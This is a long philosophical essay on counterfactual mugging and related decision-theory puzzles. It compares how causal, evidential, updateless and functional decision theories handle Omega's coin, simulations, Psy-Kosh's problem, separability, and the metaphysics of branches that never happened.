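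Another commenter refused to pay because the damage seemed to fall only on someone who doesn't exist: "Every route to me getting punished goes through my non-existent alter." That fairly describes Nesov's case, but it is wrong here. Someone pointed out in reply that the prediction in the envelope is a fact about the actual world. The way you decide causes both the prediction and your choice, so if you announce that you would refuse on either result, you should expect the damage. The commenter ended up unsure who was supposed to know what, and Leong, who had been editing the wording during the discussion, added the list of steps.

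The reply persuades by pointing to a correlation between your choice and an actual loss. The critic uses the same correlation to explain why EDT recommends paying, and the new stakes make that explanation easier to accept. With these stakes, EDT recommends paying if doing so raises the probability that you would have paid on the other result by more than one in a million. The envelope also works much like the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. So the 2026 version makes refusing look worse, but it doesn't strengthen the inference to Nesov's case.

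### The causal defence

A follower of CDT still refuses, because the prediction is already in the envelope and keeping the dollar can't change it. One commenter granted that cases like this can exploit CDT but called the theory "vulnerable but not dominated", since such cases don't show that another theory always does at least as well. Leong replied that no one can say whether CDT is dominated without first specifying which decision problems to include. The commenter then asked why the new case should persuade defenders of CDT who already know that they lose money to Omega.

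Schwarz gives such people a defence in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), which discusses a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only the opaque box. After choosing, but before looking inside, you must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

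| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | +$125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | +$75 | +$75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | +$25 | +$25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | +$175 | −$25 |

Once you have chosen your boxes, you are almost certain that the predictor foresaw your choice, so you bet "right". But another row would have paid $50 more whatever the prediction was (the bottom row if you took one box, the second row if you took two). Ahmed argues that if CDT's defenders object to single acts that are sure to do worse than an alternative, they should also object to such sequences of acts.

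Schwarz disagrees, on the grounds that you can control only the choice in front of you. When you choose the boxes, your later bet is like another person's act, and by the time you bet, you can no longer change which boxes you chose. Similarly, two people who both confess in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone.

This defence fits the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma even better than it fits Newcomb Insurance. In Newcomb Insurance you make both choices, but here, after tails, you never make the choice you would have faced after heads. You can only pay now or refuse now, so "always pay" is not one of your options. The defence is consistent, but it leaves CDT's followers $9,900 poorer than people who always pay, or $999,999 poorer in the 2026 version. People who accept a similar loss in Newcomb's problem can accept this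 one, and those who don't can switch to EDT or TDT and still refuse Omega in Nesov's case.

### Betting on Omega's coin

Cousin_it had another argument, which applies to Nesov's own game. Suppose you can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. A refuser who bets nothing ends up with $0 on either result. A payer can bet $5,050 on tails:

Heads: $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950

Tails: $5,050 − $100 = $4,950

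The payer now has a certain gain equal to what was only her average gain before. The refuser can't catch up by betting too. If she stakes $*X* on heads, she gets $*X* after heads and −$*X* after tails. The payer then stakes $(*X* − 5,050) on heads, where a negative number means a bet on tails, and gets

Heads: $10,000 + $*X* − $5,050 = $4,950 + $*X*

Tails: −($*X* − $5,050) − $100 = $4,950 − $*X*

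She is $4,950 ahead of the refuser on both results. No pair of even-odds bets can put the refuser ahead on both, because an even-odds bet adds to one result exactly what it takes from the other. A payer's two results therefore always add up to $9,900, and a refuser's to $0.

This answers the complaint that nobody who sees tails in Nesov's case has gained anything by being willing to pay. Here, a payer who bet has $4,950 on tails. The argument also applies to refusers who accept only the limited rule about policies that do better on every result, because paying is part of such a policy once the bet is included.

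After tails, however, the payer has already won $5,050 when Omega asks for its $100. If she refuses, she keeps all of it, so she again needs a reason to pay. Before the toss, her willingness to pay makes the bet safe. A refuser who placed the same bet would have $5,050 after tails, $100 more than the payer, but after heads she would lose $5,050 and get nothing from Omega to cover it.

Leong objected that the bet changes the problem, because anyone who knew about the game in time to bet could precommit instead. Someone might bet on the coin for another reason, but to choose a bet that offsets Omega's payments, she has to know about the deal and expect to go through with it. Knowing about the game doesn't guarantee that she can bind herself, since she might have a bookmaker but no way to make an enforceable promise. That would be odd, though, because a bookmaker who can hold her to a $5,050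 bet on the coin could presumably also hold her to a $1,000 bet that she will pay Omega. The second bet would serve the same purpose as Nesov's contract.

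## The chance that you are the simulation

Nesov doesn't specify how Omega predicts what you would do. If Omega simulates you, paying may win $10,000 for an actual person, even if you had no chance to bet on the coin or plan ahead.

If the coin lands heads, Omega needs to know how you would have answered after tails. Suppose Omega finds out by running a detailed copy of you on a computer. The copy hears that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100, and its experience is just like the one you would have had. So when you hear the request, you may be the real person after tails or the copy after heads. Philosophers use the term "self-locating uncertainty" for not knowing which of several observers you are.

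If you are the real person, paying costs you $100. If you are the copy, you have no real money to lose, and by agreeing you make Omega give $10,000 to the real person outside. One observer hears the request after each result, so with a fair coin you should give each possibility a credence (a degree of belief) of one half. Paying is then worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The figure equals the expected gain before the toss, but here you calculate it after hearing the request and taking it into account. You don't know that the real coin landed tails, so you can't rule out the $10,000. Even CDT recommends paying, because the copy's answer causes Omega's payment.

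The credence of one half depends on when Omega runs the simulation. If it always runs one before the toss, you could be a copy whose coin will land heads, a copy whose coin will land tails, or the real person after tails. These three cases are equally likely, so paying has an expected value of ($10,000 + $0 − $100) / 3 = $3,300, and you should still pay.

People first made this argument about Newcomb's problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted it on his blog in 2005, and Neal (2006) gave another version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson calls predicting your choice "you-complete", meaning that anything able to do it reliably must contain a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you. Neal agrees in his 2026 paper that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require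 such a simulation, because your choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or your pencil breaks. If you are as likely to be the copy as the real person, then even under CDT, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking two.

### What the copy has to be like

The argument assumes that the simulation is conscious. If it isn't, and you know that you are, you know that you are the real person and that the coin landed tails. Neal takes a functionalist view, on which anything that works the way your mind does has experiences like yours. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) distinguishes two objections to the idea that an agent could be unsure whether it is in a simulation. One is that nobody can simulate consciousness, even in principle. The other is that a capable agent could always find out in practice, for example by running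 a randomly chosen experiment that the simulation gets wrong.

The argument for paying also requires the copy to care about the person outside. Omega will presumably switch the copy off soon after it answers, so it will never spend the $10,000. If it cares only about what happens to itself, its answer doesn't matter to it, and you should choose as though you were the real person and refuse. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and it can never be sure that it isn't that person. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent. Who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future.

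That reply seems too quick, because your future self will grow out of you, while the person outside and the copy are two separate continuations of one past. One LessWrong commenter, who valued continuity, would not want to be thrown into the sun even if someone then simulated him perfectly. A commenter on *SUDT*, a post about a simplified version of UDT, wasn't sure that UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because UDT seems incompatible with selfishness. If you copy a UDT agent, both copies will care equally about how the first one fares. A selfish person can reject the simulation argument because, if she is the copy, she needn't care how the person outside fares. Still, the argument doesn't require her to care about selves who don't exist, since in that case the person outside is real.

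A further difficulty is that Omega is supposed to be honest, yet if you are the copy, it told you the coin landed tails when the real coin landed heads. Omega may have been describing a simulated coin, or it may be honest only with real people. But if you take Nesov's stipulations at face value, you know the coin landed tails, so you know you are not the copy.

### Counting simulations

Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails and offers only $100 after heads. Being a payer is now a bad policy, which loses

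0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50

on average. But suppose also that after heads Omega runs two simulations of you instead of one. Of the three observers who might hear the request, two are copies, so you might give a credence of 2/3 to being a copy. Paying then seems to be worth

2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

The commenter who devised this example pointed out that if you played the game many times, Omega would take more and more of your money.

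The defender of the simulation argument replied that two copies can't each be solely responsible for a single payment of $100. If you credit each with half, paying has an expected value of 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, a loss of about 33 cents, so you refuse. This fix gives the right answer, but it adds a rule about sharing credit to what looked like an ordinary expected value calculation.

The same commenter then imagined that Omega predicts perfectly without creating anything conscious, but you have a penniless friend called Bill. Whenever Omega's coin lands heads, Bill makes a copy of you and gives it the experience of hearing Omega's request. Nothing the copy says affects Omega. With the standard amounts and a credence of one half that you are Bill's copy, CDT values paying at −$50 and recommends refusing. EDT values paying at $4,950, because paying as Bill's copy would be conclusive evidence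 that Omega has rewarded the real you. Without Bill, EDT recommends refusing. It is hard to believe that Bill's copying should affect whether you ought to pay, and the defender of the simulation argument refused to pay in this case.

### Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem

A puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh produces a similar conflict without any copies. In *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people who all want to help children in Africa sit in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the organiser picks one of them at random as a "decider". If it lands tails, nine of them are deciders. The organiser tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many deciders there are. Each decider says "yea" or "nay", and the answers determine a donation to charity.

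| Deciders' answers | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose "nay", which is worth $700 for certain, while "yea" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550. Now suppose you learn that you are a decider. You had a 90% chance of becoming one after tails and a 10% chance after heads, so you should now be 90% confident of tails. If the other deciders will answer as you do, "yea" is worth

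0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

and "nay" is still worth $700. You seem to have a good reason to abandon the plan, and so does every other decider.

The $910 is the correct average for games in which you are a decider and everyone says "yea", although several people who tried to solve the puzzle called it a mistake. In the other half of games you are not a decider, and the average donation is only 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. The average across all games is therefore $550. So a policy of saying "nay" costs the charity $210 on average when you are a decider and gains it $510 when you are not. This is much like Omega's offer, because the gain comes in a situation that you know you are not in.

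The conflict depends on treating your answer as evidence of what the others will say, as EDT does. CDT holds their answers fixed. If you expect the others to keep to the plan and say "nay", then saying "yea" produces a donation only after heads, so it is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10, compared with $700 for "nay". If you expect them all to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70. CDT therefore gives you no reason to abandon a plan that you expect the others to follow, whether the plan is good or bad.

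Sharing the credit also removes the conflict here. If each of nine deciders counts only a ninth of the donation, "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

### Counterfactual mugging as the limiting case

In July 2026 a LessWrong writer argued that anyone who keeps to the plan in Psy-Kosh's problem should also pay Omega. The writer turns one case into the other in steps, given here with Nesov's amounts.

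1. Omega offers you a deal that takes $100 from you if the coin landed tails and gives you $10,000 if it landed heads. After tails it puts the deal to you. After heads it puts the deal to a simulation of you that believes the coin landed tails.
2. Make the difference between the two results less sharp. Omega lets you choose with a probability of 90% after tails and 10% after heads, and it applies your decision even when it doesn't let you choose.
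3. Replace these probabilities with ten copies of you who share a bank account. After tails nine of them receive a green marble, and after heads only one does. Omega offers the deal to the copies with marbles, for a single payment into or out of the account.

Step 3 is Psy-Kosh's problem with "yea" and "nay" reversed, so accepting the deal is the better plan. As the chance of tails given a marble rises from 90% towards 100%, the case gets closer to Nesov's.

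With ten copies and these amounts, there is no conflict yet. A copy who sees a green marble and updates on it still values the deal at 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910. The conflict appears once tails is more than about 99% likely. With 1,000 copies, of whom 999 get marbles after tails and one after heads, the deal is worth $4,950 as a plan, but a copy with a marble values it at

0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90

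Someone who accepts the deal here because it was the better plan already gives weight to situations in which she has no marble. It would be odd for her to stop doing so when the chance of heads falls from one in a thousand to zero.

However, accepting the deal can be justified in another way. In every version with copies, one of them actually receives the offer after heads, and by agreeing puts $10,000 into an account they all share. A copy who divides the credit among everyone with a marble therefore accepts the deal, however many copies there are. In Nesov's case, if Omega doesn't simulate, you are the only one who decides after tails and nobody decides after heads. You then have nobody to share the credit with, so paying is worth −$100. A person can therefore keep to the plan in Psy-Kosh's problem and still refuse Omega. The disputed move is from step 2 to step 3, which replaces a possibility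 in which Omega never asks you with an actual copy that it does ask.

### What causal decision theory can justify

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether a follower of CDT can always find reasonable beliefs about which observer she is that would allow her to follow the best advance plan. That plan is the policy with the highest expected utility before the problem starts, when following a policy counts as evidence about predictions. CDT allows a policy, in their sense, if someone who expects to follow it would not do better by departing from it in her current choice.

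The calculation starts from a rule called generalised thirding, which makes your probability of being in a position proportional to the average number of times someone occupies it. Under this rule, the probability that you are a simulation is 1/2 if Omega runs one simulation and 2/3 if it runs two.

The simulation argument also works with an unreliable predictor. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem with a 75% accurate predictor, which simulates you half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. An Omega that worked this way would simulate you after half of all heads results. Your credence in being the simulation would then be 1/3, and paying would be worth 1/3 × $10,000 − 2/3 × $100, or about $3,267. If Omega simulates often enough to be right with probability *q*, you should pay when *q* is above 0.505, which is the same threshold as in the policy calculation.

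Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, with generalised thirding, CDT always allows the best plan when all the dependence comes from exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors that respond to your policy in more complicated ways. If a predictor behaves as though it sampled your choice several times and applied some rule to the results, CDT still allows the best plan. If its response is continuous, so that a tiny change in your probabilities never makes it jump, you can approximate it as closely as you like with simulations. If the response also has a definite rate of change everywhere, you don't need to imagine simulations. A rule they call "generalised generalised thirding" gives the probability that you are the predictor's prediction, based partly on how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in your policy.

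By these theorems, the best plan is among those CDT allows, but CDT may also allow worse ones. It does so with the Omega that asks for $101, if that Omega runs two simulations and pays $100 only when both agree to pay. Someone who expects to refuse will keep refusing, because one copy can't win the money alone. But someone who expects to pay thinks the other copy will agree, so she values paying at $33 and keeps doing it, although her policy loses 50 cents on average. In one of the paper's own examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, CDT allows three policies, one of which has the lowest expected utility possible.

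The approach fails when a tiny change in what you are likely to do can abruptly change the prediction. Imagine that a demon poisoned your wine if it predicted any chance, however small, that you would drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to you, abstaining 0 and poisoned wine −100, so the best plan is never to drink. But if you are certain that you will abstain, you are also certain that the wine is good, so as the real person you would gain by drinking it. As the demon's simulation, you would have no reason to abstain either, because you expect the real person to leave the wine alone whatever the demon does. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT doesn't allow abstaining under any reasonable beliefs about which observer you are. Reasonable beliefs must, among other things, give some probability to being an exact copy of yourself that exists, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

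It also fails if you and the simulation can't randomise independently. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box your simulation did not take. If you each toss your own coin, you pick the full box half the time and gain 50 cents on average. If your choices always match, you always get the empty box, so you do best to take neither. Under CDT you would still take one, because one of the boxes always looks worth the $1.

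Neither failure affects Nesov's case as long as Omega's chance of predicting payment changes smoothly with your chance of paying. The theorems then show that certain beliefs would justify paying, but they don't give you an independent reason to hold those beliefs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even if the predictor runs no simulation, perhaps you should treat anything that will act exactly as you do as a copy of yourself, and so think you might be "an entity in the Demon's mind". A refuser can answer that she knows she is a person with a wallet.

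### Updating on your own existence

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also objects to choosing beliefs because of the actions they support. The self-indication assumption, which generalised thirding resembles, weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who see what you see. A more cautious rule only excludes worlds where nobody sees it. The choice of rule can change what a follower of EDT does. If Omega asks for $101 and runs two simulations, the cautious rule leaves the probability of heads at one half, so she values paying at −$0.50 and refuses. Under the self-indication assumption, she gives heads a probability of 2/3 and pays.

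Critics conclude that followers of EDT should not use the self-indication assumption. In their main example, experimenters wake Sleeping Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between the two awakenings. Before the toss, they offer her a bet that wins $17 after heads and loses $14 after tails. Each time she wakes, they offer another bet that loses $19 after heads and wins $6 after tails. The first bet has a positive expected value. On waking, she thinks tails has a probability of 2/3 and expects to make the same choice at both awakenings, so accepting seems to be worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

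*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* answers that if Beauty could commit on Sunday, she would rule out this combination of bets. If she couldn't, she faces a new decision on waking, and the combined loss from the bets doesn't show that accepting this one is a mistake. By the same reasoning, people should commit to paying Omega if they can, and refuse if they are "born into" the problem. The post adds that it would be strange for your opinion about how a coin landed to depend on whether you follow CDT or EDT, or on how much you care about other people.

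This position is consistent but has odd results. A follower of EDT who updates this way will pay the Omega that asks for $101 and runs two simulations, even though this policy loses money on average. She will also refuse an Omega that asks for $100, offers $10,000 and runs no simulation, even though a policy of paying would gain her $4,950 on average.

### Predictors that do not simulate

Neal argues that a predictor can do much better than chance without simulating anyone. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might consult church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and is right 80% of the time. This method creates no copy of you, so Neal thinks you should take both boxes. If Omega predicted this way, being a payer would still be the better policy, by $2,950 on average. But when you heard the request, you would know that you were the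 real person and that paying would only cost you $100. Similarly, in the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Bob only has to reason about how Alice thinks, so she has no grounds to suspect that she exists only in his imagination.

The gap is widest for predictors that are barely better than chance. At 51% accuracy, the policy of paying still has an expected value $50 higher than refusing, but Omega might achieve that accuracy by looking at your age and your shoes. You could describe such an Omega as simulating you 2% of the time and guessing otherwise, and from that description you would calculate that you should pay. But if you know it only looked at your age and shoes, the description is false and you have no reason to act on it.

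If you don't know how Omega predicts, even a small suspicion that it simulates you can justify paying. Let *s* be the probability that it would run a conscious simulation of you after heads. Paying is worthwhile when *s* × $10,000 is more than $100, so anyone who cares about the person outside the simulation should pay if she thinks *s* is more than 1%. A very accurate Omega would make that suspicion reasonable. But if Nesov added to his story that Omega never simulates anyone, the suspicion would be gone. Some people who pay think this addition should make no difference, because the coin, the sums and the accuracy of the prediction would be the same. They need a reason that still applies when they are certain that they are the real person and that the coin landed tails.

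## Whether branches that did not happen matter

If you are certain that you are the real person and that the coin landed tails, you can justify paying only by giving some weight to what would have happened after heads. Someone who refuses to pay gives it no weight, relying on separability, the principle that the value of an option now does not depend on branches already ruled out.

A prospect (*x*, *y*) gives you *x* after heads and *y* after tails. If Omega never errs, a payer faces the prospect ($10,000, −$100) and a refuser faces ($0, $0). Separability is the principle that once you know the coin landed tails, you should rank prospects by their second entries alone. On that ranking you should refuse, because −$100 is less than $0. A payer can accept everything else the refuser says about the case, but she has to reject separability.

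The sure-thing principle, which economists and philosophers discuss more often, is a rule for choosing before you learn anything. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (Thoma 2018) illustrates it with a journey to work. If you would rather take the train than cycle when it rains, and the two are equally good when it is dry, you should take the train when you don't know whether it will rain. The principle doesn't tell you to refuse Omega, because being a payer is better given heads and being a refuser is better given tails. The payer ranks policies by their average value, which satisfies the principle. So she can follow the standard theory of choice before the toss and reject separability afterwards.

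### Hammond's argument and the independence axiom

The standard theory says that you should maximise expected utility, and one of its central assumptions is the independence axiom. For any lotteries *L*, *M* and *N*, and any probability *p* above zero, it says that

*L* is at least as good as *M* if and only if *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* is at least as good as *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*

where *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* means getting *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise. Adding the same chance of the same thing to both options should not change which one you prefer.

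Many people violate the axiom in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. You choose first between lotteries A and B, then between C and D, and the prize in each lottery depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
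| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People often choose B over A, for the certain million, and then C over D. But A and B differ only on the last eleven tickets, and C and D differ on those tickets in the same way. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C.

The economist Peter Hammond defended the axiom in 1988 by spreading such choices over time, and he returned to the approach in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). Suppose you choose only after learning that the ticket is one of the last eleven. Whichever pair you started with, you now face the same choice between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If you take the million in the second problem, you end up with lottery D, although you preferred C at the start.

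As Thoma explains the argument, Hammond requires you, at each step, to choose what you prefer among the options still open, and also to end up with the plan you would have picked at the start. Hammond proved that, given some technical assumptions, only people who maximise expected utility can always do both.

With Omega, though, even someone who maximises expected utility can't both follow the best initial plan, which is to pay, and take the best option still open after tails, which is to keep the $100. The two conflict because Omega's reward on heads depends on what you would have done on tails. In an ordinary decision tree, what you receive on one branch doesn't depend on what you would have done on another.

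Thoma argues that Hammond's two requirements rest on different views of what a person is trying to achieve. Someone who aims at each moment for the best prospect then available makes no mistake by abandoning an earlier plan, while someone who aims to have faced the best prospect at the outset makes no mistake by passing up the best option available later. Neither aim supports both requirements. If this is right, the payer and the refuser have different aims, and each can fault the other only for failing to achieve an aim the other doesn't have.

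Thoma thinks a stronger complaint against people with Allais's preferences is that they will spend money to bind themselves. A refuser who hears about Omega in time would do the same, paying $10 for a contract that forces her to hand over the $100. She then ends up with $9,990 after heads or −$110 after tails, $10 less either way than someone who pays the $100 without a contract. She can answer that those better results were never available to her, because without the contract she would have refused.

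### Machina's mother

Hammond's argument depends on the idea that a risk stops mattering once it is over. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects this with the example of a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This preference violates the independence axiom, which implies that a toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as each of them.

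A mother tosses a coin to decide whether Abigail or Benjamin gets a treat, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that their mother would rather toss a coin than give Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. If separability is correct, he has a good argument, since the options are the same as before the first toss. But Machina expects her to tell him that he has had his chance. In a passage Thoma quotes, Machina describes a risk you ran that did not materialise as "gone in the sense of having been consumed". It can still affect what you want next, just as the lunch you ate affects what you want for dinner.

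The mother's choice has something in common with the payer's. If she always tossed again when Benjamin lost, his chance of the treat would be

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

and the first toss would not have been fair. It was a fair toss only because she wouldn't repeat it. Similarly, the toss was a good gamble for you only if you were going to pay after tails.

But the mother gives up nothing by refusing to toss again, because she doesn't mind which child gets the treat, while the payer gives up $100. The mother also values a fair chance for its own sake, whereas most people who meet Omega want money, and having once had a good chance of $10,000 doesn't buy anything. A payer could insist that she values having had the chance. But Thoma points out that if such preferences count as basic aims, someone with a strong enough love of certainty could rationally choose a safe option that is worse than the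 alternative whatever happens. So Machina's reply may permit you to pay if you value past chances this way, but it can't show that a refuser should pay.

People don't reliably behave like Machina's mother, either. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could aim for fair chances or fair outcomes. Most commonly, they chose fair chances beforehand and switched to fair outcomes afterwards. This might be inconsistency over time, or people might not judge an act by its consequences alone.

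### What Garrabrant's claim means for expected utility

In a passage Leong quotes in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Garrabrant objects that every argument for utility theory assumes or implies that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". He concludes that the concept of maximising expected utility is a mistake, and says John von Neumann didn't notice the mistake because he was too busy inventing the field.

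Hammond's argument fits this description, and so do the money-pump arguments with which Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory. In a money pump, someone accepts a series of trades, each of which she prefers to what she has, and ends up with what she started with but less money. She loses money because she considers only what is still available at each trade. If she had stuck to a plan made at the start, she could have turned down the trade that completes the loop. Garrabrant is right about arguments meant to show that people lose by their own standards, but "every argument" may be too strong, since you can find the sure-thing principle plausible without imagining that you learn anything.

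Paying Omega is consistent with the independence axiom, because UDT ranks policies by expected utility and any such ranking satisfies the axiom. But the payer no longer has Hammond's reason for accepting the axiom. She chooses one policy and keeps to it, so she makes no later choice that could conflict with it, however she ranks policies.

Rejecting separability is not enough to justify paying. The $4,950 is an expected value, and someone who rejects separability can rank policies in other ways. Suppose she ranks them by their worst result, which is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. She then adopts the policy of refusing, and she is as updateless as the payer because she hasn't updated on anything. Justifying payment also takes a reason to weigh the two results by their probabilities, and many of the usual reasons assume separability.

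### Whether the heads branch exists

Even if a ruled-out branch can matter, the payer still has to explain why this one does. She might say that the branch is real and that the person in it really gets the money. Elias Schmied argues in his essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (online by July 2026) that disputes about FDT depend on claims of this kind, which defenders of FDT usually leave unstated.

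Schmied's example is blackmail. Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100, and would not have made the threat if it had predicted that you would refuse. Everyone agrees that you should make yourself a person who refuses before this happens. FDT also tells you to refuse if you have never thought about the matter and the threat is in front of you. Schmied sees three ways to make sense of that advice:

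- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing you prevent the blackmail there.
- By refusing, you make it true that Omega never threatened you.
- You may be the abstract computation that settles what you do, and on which Omega's prediction also depends.

Schmied finds claims like these plausible, and in the outline of a series called *Decision theory and metaphysics* promises to argue that the ones you need are true. Schmied complains that people argue about what "rational" means, or about who ends up richer, when they really disagree about what exists.

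These answers do not all carry over to counterfactual mugging. If a blackmailer can predict you perfectly, refusing to pay might mean that the blackmailer never made the threat, but the coin landed tails whether or not you pay the $100.

Nesov's postscript specifies that the coin is deterministic, so almost nobody in other quantum branches collects the $10,000. This is a problem for the appeal to other branches. Schmied notices it in another essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, writing that heads on a deterministic coin "could never have been real".

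To get around this, the payer needs a much larger reality than quantum mechanics offers. Wei Dai, commenting on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, recalls that the original post on UDT took as its default Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists physically. That reality includes a world in which Omega's coin lands heads. Dai thinks the view fits well with refusing to update on a coin toss, because if every possible world exists, it is unclear why you should give zero weight to the ones you don't see. But it fits badly with a logical coin, where an unknown mathematical fact replaces the toss, because the payer would then need impossible worlds to exist as well.

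If you think you may be an abstract computation, you can reason much as you would if you thought you might be a simulation, but without assuming that Omega runs one. The computation receives the input "tails" whether the real coin landed tails or Omega is working out, after heads, what you would have done. As with a simulation, paying is worthwhile if you think there is more than about a 1% chance that you are the computation Omega is considering after heads. This threshold depends on the reward. If Omega offered $150 instead of $10,000, the chance would have to be above 40% for paying to be worthwhile, but UDT would still recommend paying, since 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25. To agree with UDT whatever the reward, you would have to put the chance at 50%, as though having a full set of experiences were no evidence that you were a living person.

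Schmied objects that you can doubt whether your experiences show you the world accurately, but this reasoning requires you to doubt that you are having them at all, which even Descartes did not do. The objection is strong against anyone who wants to derive UDT's advice from uncertainty alone. But a person who thinks there is only a 2% chance that this strange picture is right could still pay Nesov's Omega.

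### Whether you can do without metaphysics

Several people who replied to Schmied thought that FDT needs no unusual view of reality. One wrote that you can have ordinary beliefs about what exists and still evaluate actions in an unusual way, by whether they belong to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked in what sense refusing blackmail is successful for an AI that someone has just created and immediately blackmailed, since refusing would only leave it worse off. Someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails can likewise ask in what sense paying is successful, since it would only leave them worse off.

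Another reply pointed out that followers of CDT also consider events that never happen. In a deterministic world they can perform only one of the acts they compare, yet nobody thinks they believe in parallel worlds. Schmied answered that ordinary theories have you imagine possibilities you could still choose to make real, whereas FDT has you imagine that your own situation is impossible. This answer doesn't quite fit the mugging, in which your situation is possible whatever you choose. But the payer counts a $10,000 reward that no choice of hers can now bring about, so she also considers more than a follower of CDT would.

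A third commenter compared FDT to poker. A good player sometimes uses a die to decide whether to fold or raise, so that her opponent can't exploit a pattern. Suppose you play one hand against an alien you will never meet again, and the die lands on fold. The commenter thought game theorists would tell you to fold even if raising had the higher expected value, and that nobody would accuse them of believing in other worlds. Schmied replied that the advice sounds right only because poker players normally meet again, and that it would be wrong in a single hand.

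A simpler flaw in the comparison is that a player who follows the die gives up nothing on average, while paying Omega costs $100. Game theorists recommend such dice as part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only her own. In equilibrium, a player randomises only between moves with the same expected value against her opponent's strategy. If raising were better than folding, she would never fold. Alice's card game from *Embedded Agency* is a better comparison, because hiding a low card does cost her $0.25, but it does not answer the refuser's question.

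Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* offers an approach for people who want to avoid the metaphysics. You resolve now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. When Omega asks for $100, you pay out of loyalty to your past self, and you may even admit that paying is irrational. A general resolution like this could cover Omega's game even if you had never heard of it, provided you resolved this before the toss. Schmied thinks the approach goes a long way but ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid metaphysics altogether.

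### Caring about people who do not exist

The payer could instead say that she cares what would have happened after heads, even though she doesn't believe that branch exists. The passage Dai recalls from the original post on UDT also allows for this, because we might have direct preferences about mathematical structures, whether or not they exist physically. Nesov's stipulation about the coin doesn't affect a payer with such preferences, because her reason for paying doesn't require any real person to receive the $10,000.

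Schmied calls this a formal trick and doubts that anyone cares about a thing without feeling at some level that it is real. That doubt seems hasty, because Machina's mother wants Benjamin to have had a fair chance and needn't believe in another world where he is eating the treat. But she cares about how an actual child was treated. It is much stranger to give up real money because you want an imaginary version of yourself to be $10,000 richer.

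Leong has asked why an agent could not lack this concern. The mathematics of UDT allows such an agent. Before the toss, an agent whose utility function counts only money in the tails branch would adopt the policy of refusing. So if the case for paying depends on this concern, paying is right only for people who have enough of it.

In the comments on *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong tried to unsettle people who don't care about branches that did not happen by saying that, from the other branch, you are the one who doesn't exist. A commenter replied, "but the other hypothetical doesn't exist, so I don't care". This is a fair answer in Nesov's case, because if there is only one world, nobody is in the other branch to take the view Leong describes.

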